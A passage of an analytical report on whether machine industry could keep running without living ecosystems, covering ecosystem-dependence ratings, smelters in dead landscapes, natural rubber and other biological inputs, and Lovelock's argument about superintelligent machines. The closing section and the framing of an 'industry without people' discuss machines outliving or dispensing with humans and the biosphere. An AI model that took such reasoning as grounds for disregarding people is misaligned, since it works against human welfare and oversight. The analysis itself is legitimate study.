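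The chip industry uses over 1 trillion litres of fresh water a year, according to the World Economic Forum's *Nature positive role of the technology sector*. That is about 2.7 million cubic metres a day, less than 3% of what the world's desalination plants can produce. At 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, desalinating all of it would take about 3.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, roughly an eighth of the electricity that TSMC alone uses. Chip plants far from the sea would need more electricity for pumping. A high score for water can therefore reflect a large need that industry could meet by other means with a modest amount of electricity. *What life does for air, water and temperature, and whether machines need it* discusses how far the water and climate services depend on living things.

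#### Zeros that mislead

The ratings cover only direct dependence, so some of the zeros are misleading. In the same table, dairies, rice mills and manufacturers of rubber and plastic goods all score 0 on biomass. A dairy can't operate without milk, but it scores 0 because it buys the milk from a farm.

A 0 for glass or chemicals therefore means only that the factory doesn't harvest anything itself. A factory that couldn't run without a plant-based ingredient would still be rated 0 if it bought that ingredient. Premise 3 also covers suppliers' needs, so these zeros can't establish it. *Biological materials in mining, energy and chip supply chains* looks for such ingredients one by one.

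Other scores are odd. Wheat mostly pollinates itself, yet it gets a 4 for pollination while rice gets a 1. This is probably because ENCORE follows an international classification of industries that gives rice its own class but groups wheat with beans and oilseeds, many of which benefit from insects. Cement gets a 5 for spiritual, artistic and symbolic services. Bekker and colleagues explain that they had too little evidence to rate cultural services, so as a precaution they gave the highest rating to every link between an industry and a cultural service.

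### Between 19% and 36% of the European economy

The Joint Research Centre included suppliers by combining the ratings with EXIOBASE, tables that record what 163 sectors in the major economies buy from one another. It then measured dependence by *value added*, roughly the value of what a business produces minus what it spends on other businesses' goods and services. It found that between 19% and 36% of value added in the European Union (EU) is highly dependent on ecosystem services.

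Each sector gets one overall score, which is the average of three numbers: how many services it depends on, its average rating across those services, and its single highest rating. Wilson and Postel-Vinay use a similar formula on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (share of services needed + average rating + highest rating) ÷ 3

They leave out water supply, because other services such as water purification already cover it. Applying their formula to the Joint Research Centre's numbers, copper mining depends on 14 of the remaining 24 services, with an average rating of about 0.57 and a highest rating of 1:

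(0.58 + 0.57 + 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.72

Wheat scores about 0.85 and solar power about 0.63. Wilson and Postel-Vinay class a supply chain as highly dependent on nature if its average score is at least 0.66. Copper mining alone exceeds that threshold, largely because of its top ratings for water purification and steady rainfall. It doesn't need soil life or pollinators, so an activity can score as highly dependent on nature mainly because it needs a lot of clean water.

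#### Why the range is so wide

The 19% figure comes from the 2022 version of ENCORE and the 36% figure from the 2024 version. The newer version has more services and generally higher ratings, so the economists raised the cut-off for "high" from about 3 to 3.25 on their scale of 0 to 5. A cut-off of 3.25 would have lowered the older version's figure from 19% to 6%, and a cut-off of 3.5 would have lowered the newer version's figure from 36% to 22%.

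No natural threshold separates a score of 3.25 from one of 3.5, so the width of the range reflects scoring choices much more than uncertainty about ecosystems. The Joint Research Centre advises readers to treat the results as order-of-magnitude estimates.

The total also includes a lot of activity that an industry without people would never need, such as farming, fishing, food processing, health care and tourism. These are among the sectors with high direct dependence on ecosystems, as are mining and construction.

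#### What the ratings leave out

ENCORE rates a typical operation anywhere in the world, so a mine beside a large river and a mine in a desert get the same score. It also assumes today's technology. The supply-chain tables are stricter, since they assume that every industry uses its inputs in fixed proportions and can't swap one for another. A method that rules out replacement can test only whether the living inputs are few, which is half of premise 3.

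The method also leaves out fossil fuels, except where fuel suppliers themselves depend on ecosystem services. A gas power station's scores therefore cover cooling water and flood protection but not its gas. This gap would be serious for most purposes, but it matters less for testing the asymmetry claim because gas and coal are stocks. They would still limit how long an industry that relied on them could run.

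Averaging across suppliers causes more trouble. Wilson and Postel-Vinay weight each supplier by its economic importance to the buyer, which they acknowledge can dilute the influence of suppliers that depend heavily on ecosystems. If a chip factory spent a thousandth of its budget on a chemical made from plants, that chemical would barely affect the factory's score, even if production would stop without it.

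### The IPBES business assessment

Governments set up the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) to review research on nature for them. Its *The methodological assessment report on the impact and dependence of business* (2026) concludes that all businesses in all sectors depend on biodiversity, which seems at first to contradict premise 3. Seventy-nine experts worked on the assessment for three years, according to *IPBES*, a news article by Dwyer, Dunne and Keating (2026). The experts rate this conclusion "well established", the highest of their four levels of confidence.

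The chapter on dependence sorts what businesses need into three kinds: materials and energy, control of conditions such as floods and erosion, and non-material benefits such as recreation and education. It counts both direct and indirect needs, so a grocery shop depends on biodiversity because farms do. By that standard, a mine also depends on biodiversity, at least through its miners' food. Premise 3 leaves that food aside. The statement that "all businesses depend" on biodiversity also doesn't specify how strongly they depend on it or whether they could use a substitute.

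IPBES is equally confident that understanding of these dependencies is "incomplete and uneven". Most studies have focused on industries with an obvious connection to nature, including farming, fishing, pharmaceuticals and tourism, and on obvious inputs such as pollination and water. In *IPBES Business and Biodiversity Assessment. Chapter 2*, Egoh, Schaafsma and colleagues (2026) describe a literature review that covered farming, fisheries and forestry, among other sectors, and mention the risk that screening tools oversimplify. If hardly anyone has looked for living inputs to turbines or microchips, a short list of known inputs is weak evidence that few exist. Waste treatment can rely on microbes, which IPBES gives as an example of a dependence that is easy to miss.

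The assessment also contains a figure that favours premise 3. Since 1992, buildings, machinery and other produced capital per person have roughly doubled, while stocks of natural capital have fallen by nearly 40%. So far, people have kept building machines while ecosystems declined. As with the environmentalist's paradox, this evidence covers only losses of the size that have already happened, and the people who built the machines still had working farms.

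### Why a small share can be a necessity

Economists have argued for decades about how to judge the importance of a small part of the economy. In 1991 the economist William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on climate change, sorted US output by its sensitivity to climate. Farming, forestry and fishing were highly sensitive but produced only about 3% of output. Another 10% or so was moderately sensitive, and the remaining 87% would hardly be affected. Nordhaus told the journal *Science* that year that climate change could not have a very large effect on the American economy because agriculture was only 3% of output.

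The reasoning uses a standard approximation:

percentage fall in total output ≈ sector's share of output × percentage fall in the sector

Multiplying farming's share of the economy by the percentage fall in harvests gives an estimate of the fall in total output. If farming is 3% of the economy and harvests fall by 10%, output falls by about 0.3%. This approximation works reasonably well for a loss of that size in a rich country that can import food. But if harvests fell by 100%, it would give a loss of only 3%, even though workers would soon have nothing to eat.

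The ecological economist Herman Daly made the best-known reply in 2000, in an essay called *When Smart People Make Dumb Mistakes*. Farming has a small share of output because food is plentiful and so cheap. If food became scarce, people would give up nearly everything else to get it, and its share would rise sharply. As an invented example, suppose food supply falls by 20%, and each 1% rise in price makes people buy only 0.2% less. The price would have to roughly triple before demand matched supply. Spending on food would rise to about 2.4 times its old level, and farming's share of the economy would rise from 3% to around 7%, even though there was less food.

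David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi showed more generally in 2019 that a sector's share is a good guide to the damage from a small shock but can badly understate the damage from a large one, especially when buyers have no good substitute. The economist Steve Keen has attacked a different part of Nordhaus's argument, the assumption that indoor work is safe from the climate. Indoor work is still disrupted if the cooling water runs out or the staff can't get there.

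The dispute was about people and food, but it also applies to the Joint Research Centre's percentages, which can overstate or understate how much industry needs ecosystems. A sector rated highly dependent on nature can keep producing after it loses an ecosystem service if a substitute exists, and a factory worth billions can stop for lack of an input worth a few euros. Places that have lost their living landscape can help show whether industry needs one around it.

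### Smelters in dead landscapes

Sudbury, in Ontario, Canada, has some of the world's richest nickel and copper deposits. From the late 1880s until 1929, companies roasted much of the ore in open heaps over burning logs to drive off its sulphur. Loggers cut down the surrounding forest, partly for this fuel, and sulphur dioxide killed much of what remained. Later smelters had chimneys, but by the 1960s they were releasing more than 2 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. The acid and metals left about 20,000 hectares of bare, blackened rock and another 80,000 hectares with only stunted trees and patches of vegetation. Thousands of lakes also became acidic.

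Nickel production grew as the forest died. In 1970, when the land was near its barest, Canada produced over 250,000 tonnes of nickel, mostly from Sudbury. The early roasting heaps had needed local trees, but companies had long since changed the process. In 1978 the local government began spreading lime on the soil and planting trees, more than 10 million so far, and the companies have cut their emissions by well over 90%. The smelters have kept running through the forest's loss and regrowth, which is strong evidence that they don't need it.

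The damage at Norilsk, in Arctic Siberia, is far larger. Smelters there have processed nickel and copper since the 1940s, and for decades they released around 2 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. Alexander Kirdyanov and colleagues studied tree rings in the region and reported in 2020 that some 24,000 square kilometres of forest, nearly the area of Sicily, had died since the 1960s. Nornickel, which owns the smelters, still produced about 205,000 tonnes of nickel in 2024, mostly from Norilsk's ore, and is the world's largest producer of palladium.

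Norilsk also gives some support to ENCORE's high climate ratings for mining. In May 2020 a fuel tank at one of its power stations failed and spilled about 21,000 tonnes of diesel. Nornickel blamed thawing permafrost under the tank's supports, Russian inspectors blamed faulty construction and poor maintenance, and both may have been right. Much of Norilsk stands on piles driven into frozen ground, so warming threatens its buildings, although the death of the forest did not.

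### Mines in a desert

The Atacama Desert in northern Chile had very little life to begin with. Parts of it get only a few millimetres of rain a year. In 2003 Rafael Navarro-González and colleagues reported that soil from its driest part contained almost no bacteria they could grow, and so little organic matter that the instruments on the Viking Mars landers would not have detected it.

Escondida, the world's largest copper mine, opened in this desert in 1990. It produced about 1.3 million tonnes of copper in the year to June 2025, more than 5% of the world's total. Copper mining has the highest possible rating for dependence on vegetation to keep rainfall steady, but Escondida has hardly any vegetation or rain around it. The rating is an average for the whole sector, which can differ this much from conditions at a particular site.

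For years the Escondida copper mine pumped its water from under the desert. Since 2020 it has used desalinated seawater, pumped about 180 km inland and 3,200 metres uphill. Lifting a cubic metre that high takes nearly 9 kilowatt-hours even with perfect pumps, two and a half times as much as removing the salt. The mine has therefore replaced a natural water supply with one that runs on electricity, on a large scale and at a price copper buyers are willing to pay. Building the system took several years and billions of dollars, even with the rest of the world's industry working normally.

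### Supplies from elsewhere

Sudbury and Norilsk kept mining and smelting after the ecosystems around them collapsed, and Escondida operates in a desert where little lives. These places are good evidence that mines and smelters can do without a local ecosystem. But the rest of the biosphere was still working. Rain kept falling on Sudbury's lakes, and the wind kept bringing in air from living forests and seas, so we can't infer from these cases what would happen if every ecosystem failed at once.

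They also relied on distant farms. Norilsk has about 175,000 people, no road or railway to the rest of Russia, and almost no farming. If each resident ate 1.8 kg of food a day, the amount Ewert and Stromgren give for an astronaut, they would eat about 115,000 tonnes a year in total, more than half a tonne for every tonne of nickel that Nornickel produces. Nearly all of it has to come by ship or plane. Sudbury's food came by rail and road, and many of Escondida's miners fly in for their shifts from cities elsewhere in Chile.

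Spare parts, explosives and processing chemicals also come from outside. Escondida's haul trucks run on tyres taller than a person, and tyres that size contain a good deal of natural rubber, which comes from trees across the Pacific.

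## Biological materials in mining, energy and chip supply chains

The natural rubber in a mine's truck tyres is probably the hardest biological material for machine industry to replace. This dependence is easy to overlook in the sector ratings, because a mine buys tyres rather than latex. Premise 3 therefore needs a second test that examines such materials one at a time.

### Natural rubber

Almost all natural rubber comes from one tropical tree, *Hevea brasiliensis*. Workers cut its bark, collect the milky latex that runs out and add acid to make it set. The world will produce about 15.3 million tonnes of natural rubber in 2026, according to a forecast in Tyre Trends (2026). That is nearly half the 2025 total for all rubber, which Macplas' *A market in pause* puts at 31.5 million tonnes. Factories make most of the rest from petroleum.

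Tyres for heavier vehicles generally contain a larger share of natural rubber. It makes up 19% of a car tyre and 34% of a truck tyre, according to American industry figures cited by the Tire and Rubber Association of Canada. Aircraft tyre treads are almost entirely natural rubber, according to USTMA's *Fast Facts About Sustainable Natural Rubber* (2025). The largest mining trucks run on six tyres of about 5 tonnes each and wear out a set in roughly a year. If a third of each tyre is natural rubber, a mine with 100 of these trucks uses about 1,000 tonnes a year, a tiny fraction of world output.

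#### Why synthetic rubber falls short

Natural rubber is mostly polyisoprene, which chemists can also make from petroleum, but the synthetic version is less tough. *Biomimetic Synthetic Rubber*, a brochure from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, attributes the difference to tiny crystals that form when natural rubber stretches and its long molecules line up. The crystals form most at the tip of a crack, where the strain is greatest, and slow the crack's growth.

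Rubber needs regular molecular chains to form crystals. Nearly every link in natural rubber has the same shape, while about 3% of the links in one synthetic version were defects. A better catalyst cut that to about 2%, which raised the average run of perfect links from about 33 (1 ÷ 0.03) to 50 (1 ÷ 0.02). The improved synthetic rubber still didn't match natural rubber, which also contains a few per cent of proteins, fats and other substances, some of which seem to help the crystals form.

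Most synthetic tyre rubber is styrene-butadiene, which heats up more than natural rubber as it flexes. A car tyre is thin enough to lose the heat, but a mining tyre is much thicker, and an aircraft tyre must bear the weight of a landing plane at more than 200 km/h. MITRE's *Is Natural Rubber the Next Critical Material to Challenge the U.S. Economy?* (2024), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, finds no good candidate to replace natural rubber in tyres for aircraft or heavy equipment.

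Fraunhofer's researchers have come closest with BISYKA, a purer polyisoprene with small amounts of biological additives. A test laboratory compared car tyres with truck-type treads made of BISYKA or natural rubber. After just under 90 km of tight circles at 25 km/h, the BISYKA tyre had lost 600 grams, about 30% less than the 850 grams lost by the natural rubber tyre. Fraunhofer also reports that BISYKA halved the loss of tread depth, but this contradicts its own measurements, in which the BISYKA tread shrank from 7.30 mm to 6.38 mm, a loss of 0.92 mm, and the natural rubber tread lost 0.94 mm.

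A short, slow test on car tyres is weak evidence of how the rubber would perform on a loaded mining truck, let alone a landing aircraft. BISYKA was also not yet an established product in March 2026, when Haute Innovation's *BISYKA biomimetic synthetic rubber* (2026) announced that a new company would market it and show a demonstration tyre in June.

MITRE's judgement that there is "no good candidate" to replace natural rubber applies to present speeds, loads and safety margins. Soviet factories made synthetic polyisoprene on a large scale from the 1960s to reduce rubber imports, and Russia still makes it. An industry with only inferior tyres could probably still run its trucks by driving them slowly and changing the tyres often.

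#### The American rubber shortage

By April 1942, Japan had cut off 97% of the United States' natural rubber supply, according to *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field, 2026). The US government responded by building 51 synthetic rubber plants at a cost of about $700 million.

American Affairs treats the programme as a model of success and notes that the country made more than forty million heavy-duty truck tyres during the war. Field is more critical. Manufacturers had to blend synthetic rubber with natural rubber in almost every product, and the blends took up to a third more labour to process. Aircraft tyres had to be made entirely of natural rubber.

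The synthetic rubber also depended partly on crops. Its main ingredient was butadiene, and up to June 1944 about three quarters of the butadiene came from factories that made it from alcohol, much of which distillers had fermented from grain. The factories that made butadiene from oil started late, but nearly all butadiene now comes from petroleum.

#### Leaf blight

Natural rubber could also run short without any wider ecological collapse. The fungus *Microcyclus ulei* causes South American leaf blight, which makes young rubber leaves shrivel and drop and can kill the tree after repeated attacks. Hashim's *South American Leaf Blight (Microcyclus ulei) of Hevea Rubber* describes the damage in Brazil, where Ford's company planted 3,200 hectares at Fordlandia in 1928, abandoned them in 1933, and then lost a second plantation twice that size. A later Brazilian planting programme ended early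 in 1986, when the disease had seriously affected 100,000 of its 150,000 hectares.

More than 90% of the world's natural rubber comes from Asia, which the fungus that causes South American leaf blight has not reached. *Biosecurity Risk of South American Leaf Blight caused by Microcyclus ulei* (Ayu, Arifin and colleagues, 2026) warns that Indonesia's wet climate suits the fungus and that many plantations there have genetically uniform trees. Travellers could carry it in on their clothes, since nearly a third of the spores in one experiment could still germinate after a week on cloth. Hashim cites the botanist Richard Evans Schultes's prediction that an outbreak would cripple South East Asia's rubber industry within five years.

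That was one expert's opinion, not a model result, and quarantine has worked so far. In *A review of a century of studies on South American leaf blight* (2018), Guyot and Le Guen report that Asia and Africa were still free of the disease and that researchers had learned more about how some trees resist it. MITRE's statement that the blight makes land unusable for new rubber trees seems too strong, because Hashim reports that Michelin runs a large plantation in Brazil and that the disease is less serious in the country's drier states.

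If the blight did reach Asia, growers would have trouble replacing the trees in time. A new rubber tree takes seven to ten years to yield latex, and stored natural rubber lasts only three to five years, according to Field. Guayule, a desert shrub, matures in about four years, and a Russian species of dandelion also grows faster than the rubber tree. The US Air Force is backing dandelion rubber for aircraft tyres, according to Air Force Materiel Command. Growers don't yet produce enough of either plant to affect the market. Both plants would help if disease struck rubber trees, but not if a wider collapse killed crops in general.

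#### Mines without giant tyres

An industry that ran out of natural rubber could switch to vehicles that run on steel wheels or tracks. The Bingham Canyon copper mine in Utah moved its ore by rail for much of the twentieth century, and large electric shovels already run on steel tracks. Conveyor belts can also carry ore, and many use synthetic rubber. Mines switched from rail to trucks because trucks can climb steeper slopes and change their route as the pit grows. Switching back would mean reshaping the pit, which takes years. Aircraft matter less for freight, since ships, trains and trucks carry nearly all of the world's freight by weight.

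Another option is to keep a small rubber crop alive. A plan for American guayule farms that Field describes implies a yield of about 0.45 tonnes of rubber per hectare per year, so a mine that needed 1,000 tonnes a year would need roughly 2,200 hectares. If nothing grew outdoors, the crop would need a very large and expensive greenhouse, though one far smaller than the area needed to feed people. Only tyres for the most demanding uses would need its rubber.

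### Other living supplies for mines

Miners once held up tunnel roofs with timber. Most now use steel bolts and sprayed concrete, and many railways have replaced wooden sleepers with concrete ones. Some deep South African mines still use stacks of timber, because wood crushes slowly as the roof sinks. Steel and cement supports can also do this, so these mines could operate without timber.

Bacteria help to produce perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's newly mined copper. Operators pile up low-grade ore and trickle acid through it. Dissolved iron attacks the copper minerals, losing its strength as it does so, and the bacteria restore it with oxygen from the air:

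4Fe²⁺ + O₂ + 4H⁺ → 4Fe³⁺ + 2H₂O

The reaction also happens without bacteria, but far too slowly to be useful. Smelters produce most of the world's copper without them, and some plants dissolve copper minerals in hot pressurised tanks. Both methods need richer material than a typical heap contains, so without the bacteria much low-grade ore would stay in the ground. But these bacteria live on minerals and air, so they would be among the last organisms affected by the loss of forests. They would disappear only if something killed microbes generally, as in Gilbert and Neufeld's thought experiment.

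Mines also use chemicals from plants to separate minerals. Pine oil helps to make the froth that lifts copper minerals out of crushed ore, but most mines now use synthetic frothers. Starch is harder to replace. Many iron mines add about half a kilogram of it per tonne of ore to stop the iron minerals from floating away with the waste quartz. Synthetic polymers can do this in trials but have had little commercial use, because starch is cheap and works well. A mine could instead dig richer ore or separate the iron with magnets, as many already do.

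Every mine and power station needs grease for its bearings. Lithium soap thickens more than half of the world's grease, and the acid in that soap usually comes from castor beans. A shortage of castor beans would affect nearly every rotating machine, but this dependence is easy to miss because buyers see only the finished grease. Suppliers also sell clay-thickened greases, which tolerate heat well but do not mix reliably with lithium greases, so mechanics would have to clean out many bearings before switching.

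### Power stations and transformers

Wood, dung, crop waste and crop-based fuels supply about a tenth of the world's energy, but only a little over 2% of its electricity. Much of this fuel goes to cooking and heating homes, which an industry without people wouldn't need. World electricity output commonly grows by more than 2% in a year, so other power sources could fairly quickly replace the electricity that industry gets from these fuels. Some factories depend on them more heavily. Paper mills burn their own wood waste, and a number of Brazilian ironworks run on charcoal, although most of the world's ironworks use coal.

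Electricity grids also depend on wood for the paper that insulates the copper windings in most large transformers, which change the voltage of the current. The paper is made from wood pulp, sits in oil and may weigh several tonnes per transformer. It limits the transformer's life because its cellulose molecules gradually break into shorter pieces until it turns brittle, typically after several decades. If all trees died, the paper already in service would last for years, though accidents and overheating would destroy some transformers sooner.

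Aramid paper, a petroleum-based material on sale since the 1960s, withstands more heat than wood paper but costs several times as much. Many smaller transformers use solid epoxy resin instead of paper, and Japanese companies have built large ones with plastic film and an insulating gas. To replace wood fibre at the highest voltages, manufacturers would have to redesign the thick insulating barriers they have made from it for generations.

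Vegetable oil is a more recent addition to transformers. Some operators choose it over mineral oil because it is harder to ignite and breaks down more easily after a spill. Without vegetable oil, these operators could use mineral oil, as most transformers still do, and accept a greater risk of fire.

### From quartz to a finished chip

Silicon for chips is made from quartz, but producing it usually also requires wood. The Task & Finish Group on Industry Resilience for Critical Minerals (2023), a British panel, scored silicon's supply risk at 4.5 out of 5 for both electronics and energy.

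#### Wood in the furnace

A smelter heats quartz with carbon in an electric furnace, and the carbon carries off the oxygen:

SiO₂ + 2C → Si + 2CO

Smelting uses at least two carbon atoms for each silicon atom. Two carbon atoms weigh 24 units and one silicon atom weighs 28, so each tonne of silicon needs at least 24 ÷ 28 ≈ 0.86 tonnes of carbon. Smelters get the carbon from some mixture of charcoal, coal, petroleum coke and wood chips. The chips supply a little carbon and keep the load loose enough for gas to pass through. If the gas escapes through a few channels instead, it carries silicon away.

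Suppose that a smelter uses only wood and charcoal. A tonne of wood chips leaves about 0.15 tonnes of usable carbon, so charcoal has to supply the other 0.71. If the charcoal is 80% carbon and each tonne takes four tonnes of wood to make, the sum is:

charcoal = 0.71 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 0.89 tonnes

wood = 1 + (0.89 × 4) ≈ 4.6 tonnes per tonne of silicon

Real furnaces lose some silicon and carbon, so they need somewhat more. The world makes roughly 5 million tonnes of silicon metal a year. Making all of it this way would take about 23 million tonnes of wood a year, on the order of 1% of the wood people now cut annually.

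Chips need very little of that silicon. Chip makers buy only about 15,000 tonnes of wafers a year. Allowing for losses in purifying and sawing, those wafers might require 50,000 tonnes of silicon from the smelters, and so about 230,000 tonnes of wood. Solar panels need well over a million tonnes of silicon a year.

Coal and petroleum coke can replace the charcoal, and many smelters, especially in China, already rely on them. They contain more of some impurities, so smelters have to choose clean grades. Wood chips are harder to replace because they keep the load loose. Without them, the operator needs another way to do this, such as pressing the coal and quartz into lumps. European researchers have also tested a process that uses aluminium instead of carbon. Making the aluminium would take a lot of electricity, but the furnace would need no wood.

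#### Wafers, water and packaging

After smelting, the supply chain uses mostly mineral materials. A factory reacts the silicon with hydrogen chloride to make a liquid, distils it and deposits very pure silicon on hot rods. Another factory melts this silicon in a quartz crucible, pulls out a single large crystal and saws it into wafers. Biological materials return in the final polish, because some polishing liquids contain a compound made from wood or cotton cellulose that helps keep the surface wet and smooth. Manufacturers have developed synthetic polymers for the same purpose, but a chip maker would have to test any change carefully, since a few scratches can ruin a wafer.

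Photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits on a wafer, come from petroleum, as do most of the plastics in a chip factory's pipes and containers. Chip factories also need extremely clean water, and often use carbon from burnt coconut shells to remove chlorine and other unwanted chemicals from it. This carbon is hard and full of very small pores. Carbon from coal is already common in water treatment, though it may crumble more easily or need replacing at different intervals. Gold mines also use coconut carbon to collect dissolved gold, but some use plastic resins or zinc instead.

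A machine seals the finished chip in black epoxy. The epoxy commonly contains a small amount of carnauba wax, from the leaves of a Brazilian palm, so that it comes out of the mould cleanly. Manufacturers can also use waxes from petroleum or brown coal.

Manufacturers add the last biological material when they solder the chip to a circuit board. Solder won't stick to tarnished metal, so the joint needs flux, a substance that removes the tarnish. Many fluxes contain rosin, the solid part of pine resin, which cleans the metal while hot and then hardens into a fairly harmless film. Synthetic fluxes are already on sale, but some leave corrosive residues that the factory has to wash off. Some production lines avoid this problem by cleaning the metal with formic acid vapour, which chemical plants make without crops.

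### Coal, oil and limestone

Coal formed from buried plants, and oil and most natural gas formed mainly from plankton and other small organisms. Much of the world's limestone, which industry needs for cement, steel and glass, formed from shells and skeletons.

These materials count as stocks because they form too slowly for organisms alive today to add a useful amount. Mining will eventually use them up, whether or not forests survive.

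At present rates of use, proved reserves would last about 50 years for oil and gas and more than 100 for coal. Proved reserves include only what companies can extract at roughly today's prices, and the amounts underground are much larger. Plastics and other chemicals take about 14% of the world's oil. If industry kept oil for those uses alone, today's proved reserves would last around 350 years (50 ÷ 0.14). Limestone is so plentiful that the total supply is hardly a constraint.

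If industry could no longer get materials from living things, it would use more fossil material in some places, such as silicon furnaces, but the extra demand would be small. If coal supplied all the carbon for today's silicon output, smelters would need about 7 million tonnes of it a year, less than a thousandth of the coal mined worldwide. Power generation uses much more, and an industry that burned coal and gas for most of its electricity would have to build other power sources within a few generations. *What life does for air, water and temperature, and whether machines need it* covers the oxygen that burning requires.

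### Sorting the inventory

In the table, "now" means a substitute is already on sale for the main industrial uses, although production would have to increase. "After redesign" means factories would have to change equipment or a process. The storage times are rough and assume dry, well-kept stores.

| Living input | Replaceable? | With what | How long a stock keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timber supports and sleepers | Now | Steel, concrete | Decades |
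| Wood and crop fuels for electricity | Now | Other power sources | Years for dry wood |
| Pine oil in copper mines | Now | Synthetic frothers | Years |
| Castor oil in grease | Now | Clay-thickened grease | About five years as grease |
| Charcoal in silicon furnaces | Now | Clean coal, petroleum coke | Decades |
| Coconut-shell carbon | Now | Coal-based carbon, resins | Decades, and plants can reheat and reuse it |
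| Pine rosin and carnauba wax | Now | Synthetic flux, fossil waxes | Years |
| Vegetable oil in transformers | Now | Mineral oil | Years in sealed containers |
| Copper-leaching bacteria | After redesign | Smelting, pressurised tanks | Years if frozen, and they regrow |
| Starch in iron mines | After redesign | Magnets, synthetic polymers | A few years |
| Paper in the largest transformers | After redesign | Aramid, plastic film and gas | Decades |
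| Wood chips in silicon furnaces | After redesign | Pressed coal and quartz, or aluminium | Years |
| Cellulose in wafer polish | After redesign | Synthetic polymers | Years as dry powder |
| Natural rubber in aircraft and giant truck tyres | No good substitute yet | Inferior synthetic tyres, or rail and conveyors instead of trucks | Three to five years |

The list supports premise 3 better than the sector ratings did, since only one row lacks a good substitute, and even there industry could change the vehicle. But the list can't be complete, because a buyer would hardly notice inputs like the castor oil, palm wax and wafer polish, and there are surely others like them.

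### When one small input runs out

A shortage of one input can halt production even when the others are plentiful. By 1944 American factories were finally making enough synthetic rubber, but they didn't have enough natural rubber to blend with it. Natural rubber was by then the smaller part of the mixture, but the shortage still limited what the factories could produce, and Field describes unusable stocks of synthetic rubber piling up.

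Peacetime shortages of minor ingredients have usually ended less badly. Guar gum, a powder from a bean grown mostly in India, thickens the liquid that drillers pump underground to crack the rock around oil and gas wells. Its price rose about tenfold between early 2011 and mid-2012. Drilling continued because companies used less guar, bought up stocks and switched many wells to thinner fluids with synthetic additives. In 1993 an explosion closed a Japanese factory that made more than half the world's supply of a resin used in chip packages. Memory-chip prices jumped, but existing stocks lasted long enough for other suppliers to increase production.

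In both cases, though, companies had only one problem to solve. If plants died everywhere, supplies of castor oil, rosin, starch, wood pulp and latex would all stop in the same year, and the same chemical companies would have to replace all of them while their staff ran out of food. A material that is "replaceable now" on its own might take years to replace if the company making the substitute were also waiting for grease.

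Stocks make the most difference here, because industry uses many of these materials slowly. In the worked example, making all the world's chips takes about 45,000 tonnes of charcoal a year, so ten years' supply would be about 450,000 tonnes. That is one two-thousandth, by weight, of the cereals the world has in store just before a new harvest. Nobody has a reason to hold that much charcoal today, but an industry that expected trouble could gather it quickly.

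The American rubber stockpile in the Second World War shows the limits of storage. It peaked at about 634,000 long tons in April 1942, less than ten months' supply at the 1941 rate of use. Rationing, a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour and some imports stretched it to the end of the war, but the government forecast that natural rubber would run out in 1946 if the fighting continued.

Field calculates that stockpiling enough extra natural rubber would have cost about $780 million, against nearly $2.2 billion to build and run the synthetic plants. He assumes that the country bought the rubber only a few years before it was needed. A permanent reserve would cost more, because managers would have to keep using the old rubber and buying fresh, which they could do only while the trees were alive. After the last delivery, an industry would have perhaps five years to lay rails in its mines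 or build factories for a better synthetic.

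## What life does for air, water and temperature, and whether machines need it

Industry can buy rubber and castor oil and store them in a warehouse. It also uses air, river water and a tolerable climate, which it can't stockpile and which living things help to maintain. Premise 4 is that the air, water and temperatures after a collapse would still suit machines. If that premise is false, finding substitutes for rubber and castor oil would not save industry.

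### Lovelock's argument

The best-known case against premise 4 comes from James Lovelock, a British chemist and inventor who died in 2022. In the 1970s he and the biologist Lynn Margulis proposed the Gaia hypothesis, that living things, air, sea and rock form one system that keeps the Earth fit for life. In his book *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that artificial beings would soon design themselves and become far more intelligent than people. He called them cyborgs, although they would contain no flesh, and did not expect them to attack us. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an extract adapted from the book for Nautilus, he argues that "Gaia will keep the peace" because the cyborgs will need people and "the whole organic world" to keep the Earth cool.

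Lovelock's reasoning starts with the Sun, which slowly brightens as it ages. Plants and plankton have helped to offset this by taking carbon dioxide out of the air, which weakens the greenhouse effect. Lovelock also thought that plants cool their surroundings directly. The NZ Herald reports that he compared a slate roof on a hot day with a nearby conifer, which cools itself by evaporating water. *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* (Powell, 2019) reports that electronic beings would also want a cool planet, because neither they nor people could tolerate more than about 50 °C. They would therefore protect living things out of self-interest.

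Lovelock limits the claim with the words "initially at least". Powell reports that the cyborgs might later replace plants with silicon versions that generate electricity, and then "organic Gaia will probably die". Lovelock also admitted that there was a substitute for the cooling. He suggested in BBC Science Focus' interview *James Lovelock* that the cyborgs could put up mirrors to reflect sunlight, and said such projects would be well within their capability. The peace would then last only until they had built something that did the job as well as plants.

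Even if the argument works, it is a reason to protect plants and plankton rather than people. Lovelock told the interviewer that people contribute more to the system's intelligence than to its metabolism, but beings far more intelligent than people would hardly need that contribution. London Review of Books' *Our Cyborg Progeny*, a review of the book, also finds it unclear why controlling the climate would require humans. A system that needed a cool planet might even be better off without people, because they have been warming it for two centuries.

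Scientists have long argued about whether life regulates the climate. Lovelock's main illustration was Daisyworld, a 1983 computer model in which dark daisies warm a cold planet and pale daisies cool a hot one, so that competition between them keeps the temperature steady. Andrew Watson, who devised the model with him, later suggested that the Earth's stability might be a precondition for complex life rather than something life always produces. On that view, any planet with observers would have had a stable climate, even if only by luck. Premise 4 does not depend on who is right, because even if plants keep the planet cool by accident, losing them would still affect machines. The important questions are how much the air, water and temperature would change without living things, and how soon.

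Rogers (2026) makes the claim more broadly in *Constraining the Technosphere*, stating that AI's operation, like human welfare, depends on the biosphere. Rogers's figures on breached planetary boundaries and the growth of data centres concern the damage industry does to living systems, but they don't show which living process a data centre needs to keep running.

### Oxygen

Powell writes that oxygen levels would plummet if the cyborgs got rid of green plants. They would fall a long way eventually, but it would take millions of years. Photosynthesis makes oxygen and plant matter together, and decay uses up both:

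CO₂ + H₂O ⇄ CH₂O + O₂

Here CH₂O stands for plant matter. A forest that is neither growing nor shrinking adds almost no oxygen to the air over a year, because animals and microbes use up what the leaves release.

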